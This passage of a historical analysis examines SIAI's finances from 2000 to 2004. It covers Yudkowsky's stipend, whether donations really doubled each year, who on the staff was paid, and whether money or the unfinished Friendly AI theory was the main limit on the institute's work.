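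For the years up to 2004, Reinhart was too generous in taking the growth in SIAI's assets as a sign that it used its money well without overspending. SIAI paid Yudkowsky, its researcher, only what donors had released for him, so a shortage of Fellowship money would not have caused a deficit. He would have had to live on his own savings, which were not part of SIAI's accounts.

Suppose donors gave $12,000 to the Fellowship fund and $10,000 to the main fund in one year. SIAI would pass the $12,000 on to Yudkowsky. If it spent $4,000 on other things, its tax return would show a $6,000 surplus, even though he had received only half his stipend.

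The timing of gifts could also produce a surplus. If SIAI received the whole $8,000 stopgap gift in November 2002 and recorded it on receipt, $4,000 would still have been in the bank on 31 December and would have added to the 2002 surplus, even though SIAI needed it for January and February. The matching drive had the same effect on a larger scale in 2004, because most of the money it brought in by October was for the following year's pay.

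SIAI had a practical reason to note on its returns that no public funds paid for Yudkowsky's grants. Charities like SIAI had to attach Schedule A, with a detailed statement if they had paid a director, and explain how they chose their grant recipients. The note does not mean the Fellowship was secure.

### Did funding double every year?

The claim in the 2005 Wikipedia copy that funding had doubled every year up to 2002 rests on at most two comparisons. The comparison between 2000 and 2001 means very little, because SIAI existed for only five months of 2000. Donations at a constant monthly rate would have been 2.4 times as high in 2001. SIAI also began taking donations from the public only in April 2001.

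If the Atkinses paid the full stipend in 2001, SIAI received at least $24,000 that year and would have needed at least $48,000 in 2002 to double that. The stipend money for 2002 came to about $28,000, made up of $20,000 from the Atkinses for the ten months to October and the $8,000 stopgap. Other gifts would have had to supply the remaining $20,000, and more if the main fund received anything in 2001.

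That is possible under the $100,000 limit, but it is hard to reconcile with the balance at the end of 2004. If the main fund took in $20,000 in one year, SIAI should have had a larger reserve, unless it spent most of the money over the next two years. The claim may refer only to general donations, which would make a doubling in 2002 easier. But then there was probably little or nothing in 2000 to compare with, so "every year" would refer to a single doubling.

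Growth at that rate did not last. It would have taken SIAI from $48,000 in 2002 to $192,000 in 2004, almost twice the limit for the form it filed.

SIAI's 2004 return could probably settle the question. On the 2001 version of Schedule A, charities entered their support for each of the four previous years. If the layout stayed the same, the 2004 return lists SIAI's support for each year from 2000 to 2003.

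### Who was paid

SIAI had more people with titles than people with pay:

| Person | Role | Start | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research Fellow | 2000 | $24,000 a year until October 2002, then grants of unknown size |
| Dmitriy Myshkin | Head of the Flare project | July 2001 | No evidence of any |
| Christian Rovner | Volunteer coordinator | September 2002 | Almost certainly none |
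| Tyler Emerson | Executive director | March 2004 | Probably paid, amount unknown |
| Michael Anissimov | Advocacy director, part-time | April 2004 | Probably none in 2004 |
| Michael Wilson | Associate researcher | June 2004 | Unknown |

Rovner was presumably a volunteer, since Emerson came later and was counted as SIAI's second full-time employee. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson also thanked Rovner, under "Volunteer Contributions," for eight weeks of steady progress.

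Emerson was probably paid, because the Wikipedia copy says SIAI hired him as an employee, but his pay may have been very low. That spring's regular donors gave $280 a month, which would not have been enough for anyone to live on.

Anissimov had volunteered for two years before he became advocacy director, and he was still thanked among the volunteers in the May bulletin. According to the Wikipedia copy, SIAI "named" him to a part-time role in 2004 and "hired" him full-time in August 2005. The wording suggests that he was unpaid at first, but this is weak evidence.

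Wilson was SIAI's second official researcher. He may have been paid something for his work, but he did not have a full-time fellowship like Yudkowsky's. SIAI was still planning a second full-time fellowship in the winter of 2005–06.

By the end of 2004, SIAI probably had two people on its payroll. Both the Fellowship and the administration depended on donors who could stop giving at any time.

### How far money was the limit

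A lack of money nearly ended Yudkowsky's full-time work in 2002, and in 2004 SIAI was still raising a subsistence salary for him. He continued his research, though, and in 2003 he published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising beliefs based on evidence, and spoke at a Foresight Institute gathering. In May 2004 SIAI released "Collective Volition", his proposal for an AI that would work out people's true preferences from their actions. He might have done more with a secure income, but there is no sign that he had to go part-time.

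The lack of money is easier to see in the rest of SIAI's work, where it sought volunteers for jobs, such as web design, that a better-funded institute could have paid someone to do. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson credited volunteers with making the progress of March and April possible, and thanked nine of them by name. He needed more to design, write and promote the website about *I, Robot*, with two months left until the film's release.

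SIAI had also needed an executive director for some time. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky discussed the need for one in an update to SL4 on 30 April 2003, ten months before Emerson's appointment. SIAI may have lacked the money for a director, or may not have found anyone suitable.

In the bulletin, SIAI also said it would "branch out" if it had enough resources to support several projects fully. Until then, it would concentrate on AI, which it considered easier to start on than linking brains to computers and easier for a small organisation to influence. This implies that a shortage of money kept SIAI from pursuing other routes to greater intelligence, but not that more money would have brought Friendly AI much sooner.

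SIAI's policy was to finish the theory of Friendly AI before building anything, and money could not directly remove that limit. Even with $1 million in 2004, SIAI would have had no AI project for a large team of programmers to work on. It could have paid more people to work on the theory, but only if it found people able to contribute.

Such people were hard to find. In the April 2003 update, Yudkowsky also discussed the need for "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book on rationality. The book would take a lot of his time, and employers don't normally respond to a shortage of money for salaries by writing one. A year later Emerson was looking for supporters of the Singularity who knew both software engineering and cognitive science, and he called the search a top priority. SIAI's development team then had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

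Emerson wrote that "volunteers who make the grade" might be able to start part-time or full-time at once, but he did not mention a salary. The shortage of programmers therefore depended on money more than it seems to, because few people with those skills could afford to work full-time without pay. A good salary would have attracted more candidates, though SIAI's requirements would have kept the number small.

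SIAI had also turned down free labour. In July 2001 a mailing-list reader suggested letting ten or twenty part-time programmers work under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky replied that SIAI might develop some of its tools that way, but not the AI itself. He argued that open-source projects worked best when programmers already understood what they were building, and were hard to start without a program that already did something impressive. An AI might need a great deal of code before it reached that point. He also thought it would need a very tightly knit team, at least at first. This technical judgement made money more important, because full-time programmers would need to be paid.

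One of the tools was presumably Flare, a programming language that SIAI launched eleven days later. SIAI designed it for the demands of seed AI and meant it to combine ideas from at least eight existing languages, including Python, Java and Lisp. According to the 2005 Wikipedia copy, SIAI shelved Flare within a year, and in 2005 was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java instead. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, so work probably stopped well before SIAI announced it.

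The 2005 copy attributes the decision to second thoughts about creating a new language, and the 2011 copy to a greater focus on Friendly AI. Both explanations may be true, and neither mentions money. A second paid researcher might have kept Flare going while Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI, but if the 2005 explanation is right, the salary would have been wasted.

On balance, money was the main limit on SIAI's administration and on how secure Yudkowsky's position was. It was probably not the main limit on building an AI, because the theory was unfinished and SIAI had found hardly anyone it wanted to hire. There is no record of SIAI turning away a qualified researcher because it could not pay, which would be the best evidence to the contrary. In 2011, Reinhart still thought donors needed to find out where the institute was "only limited by a lack of cash".
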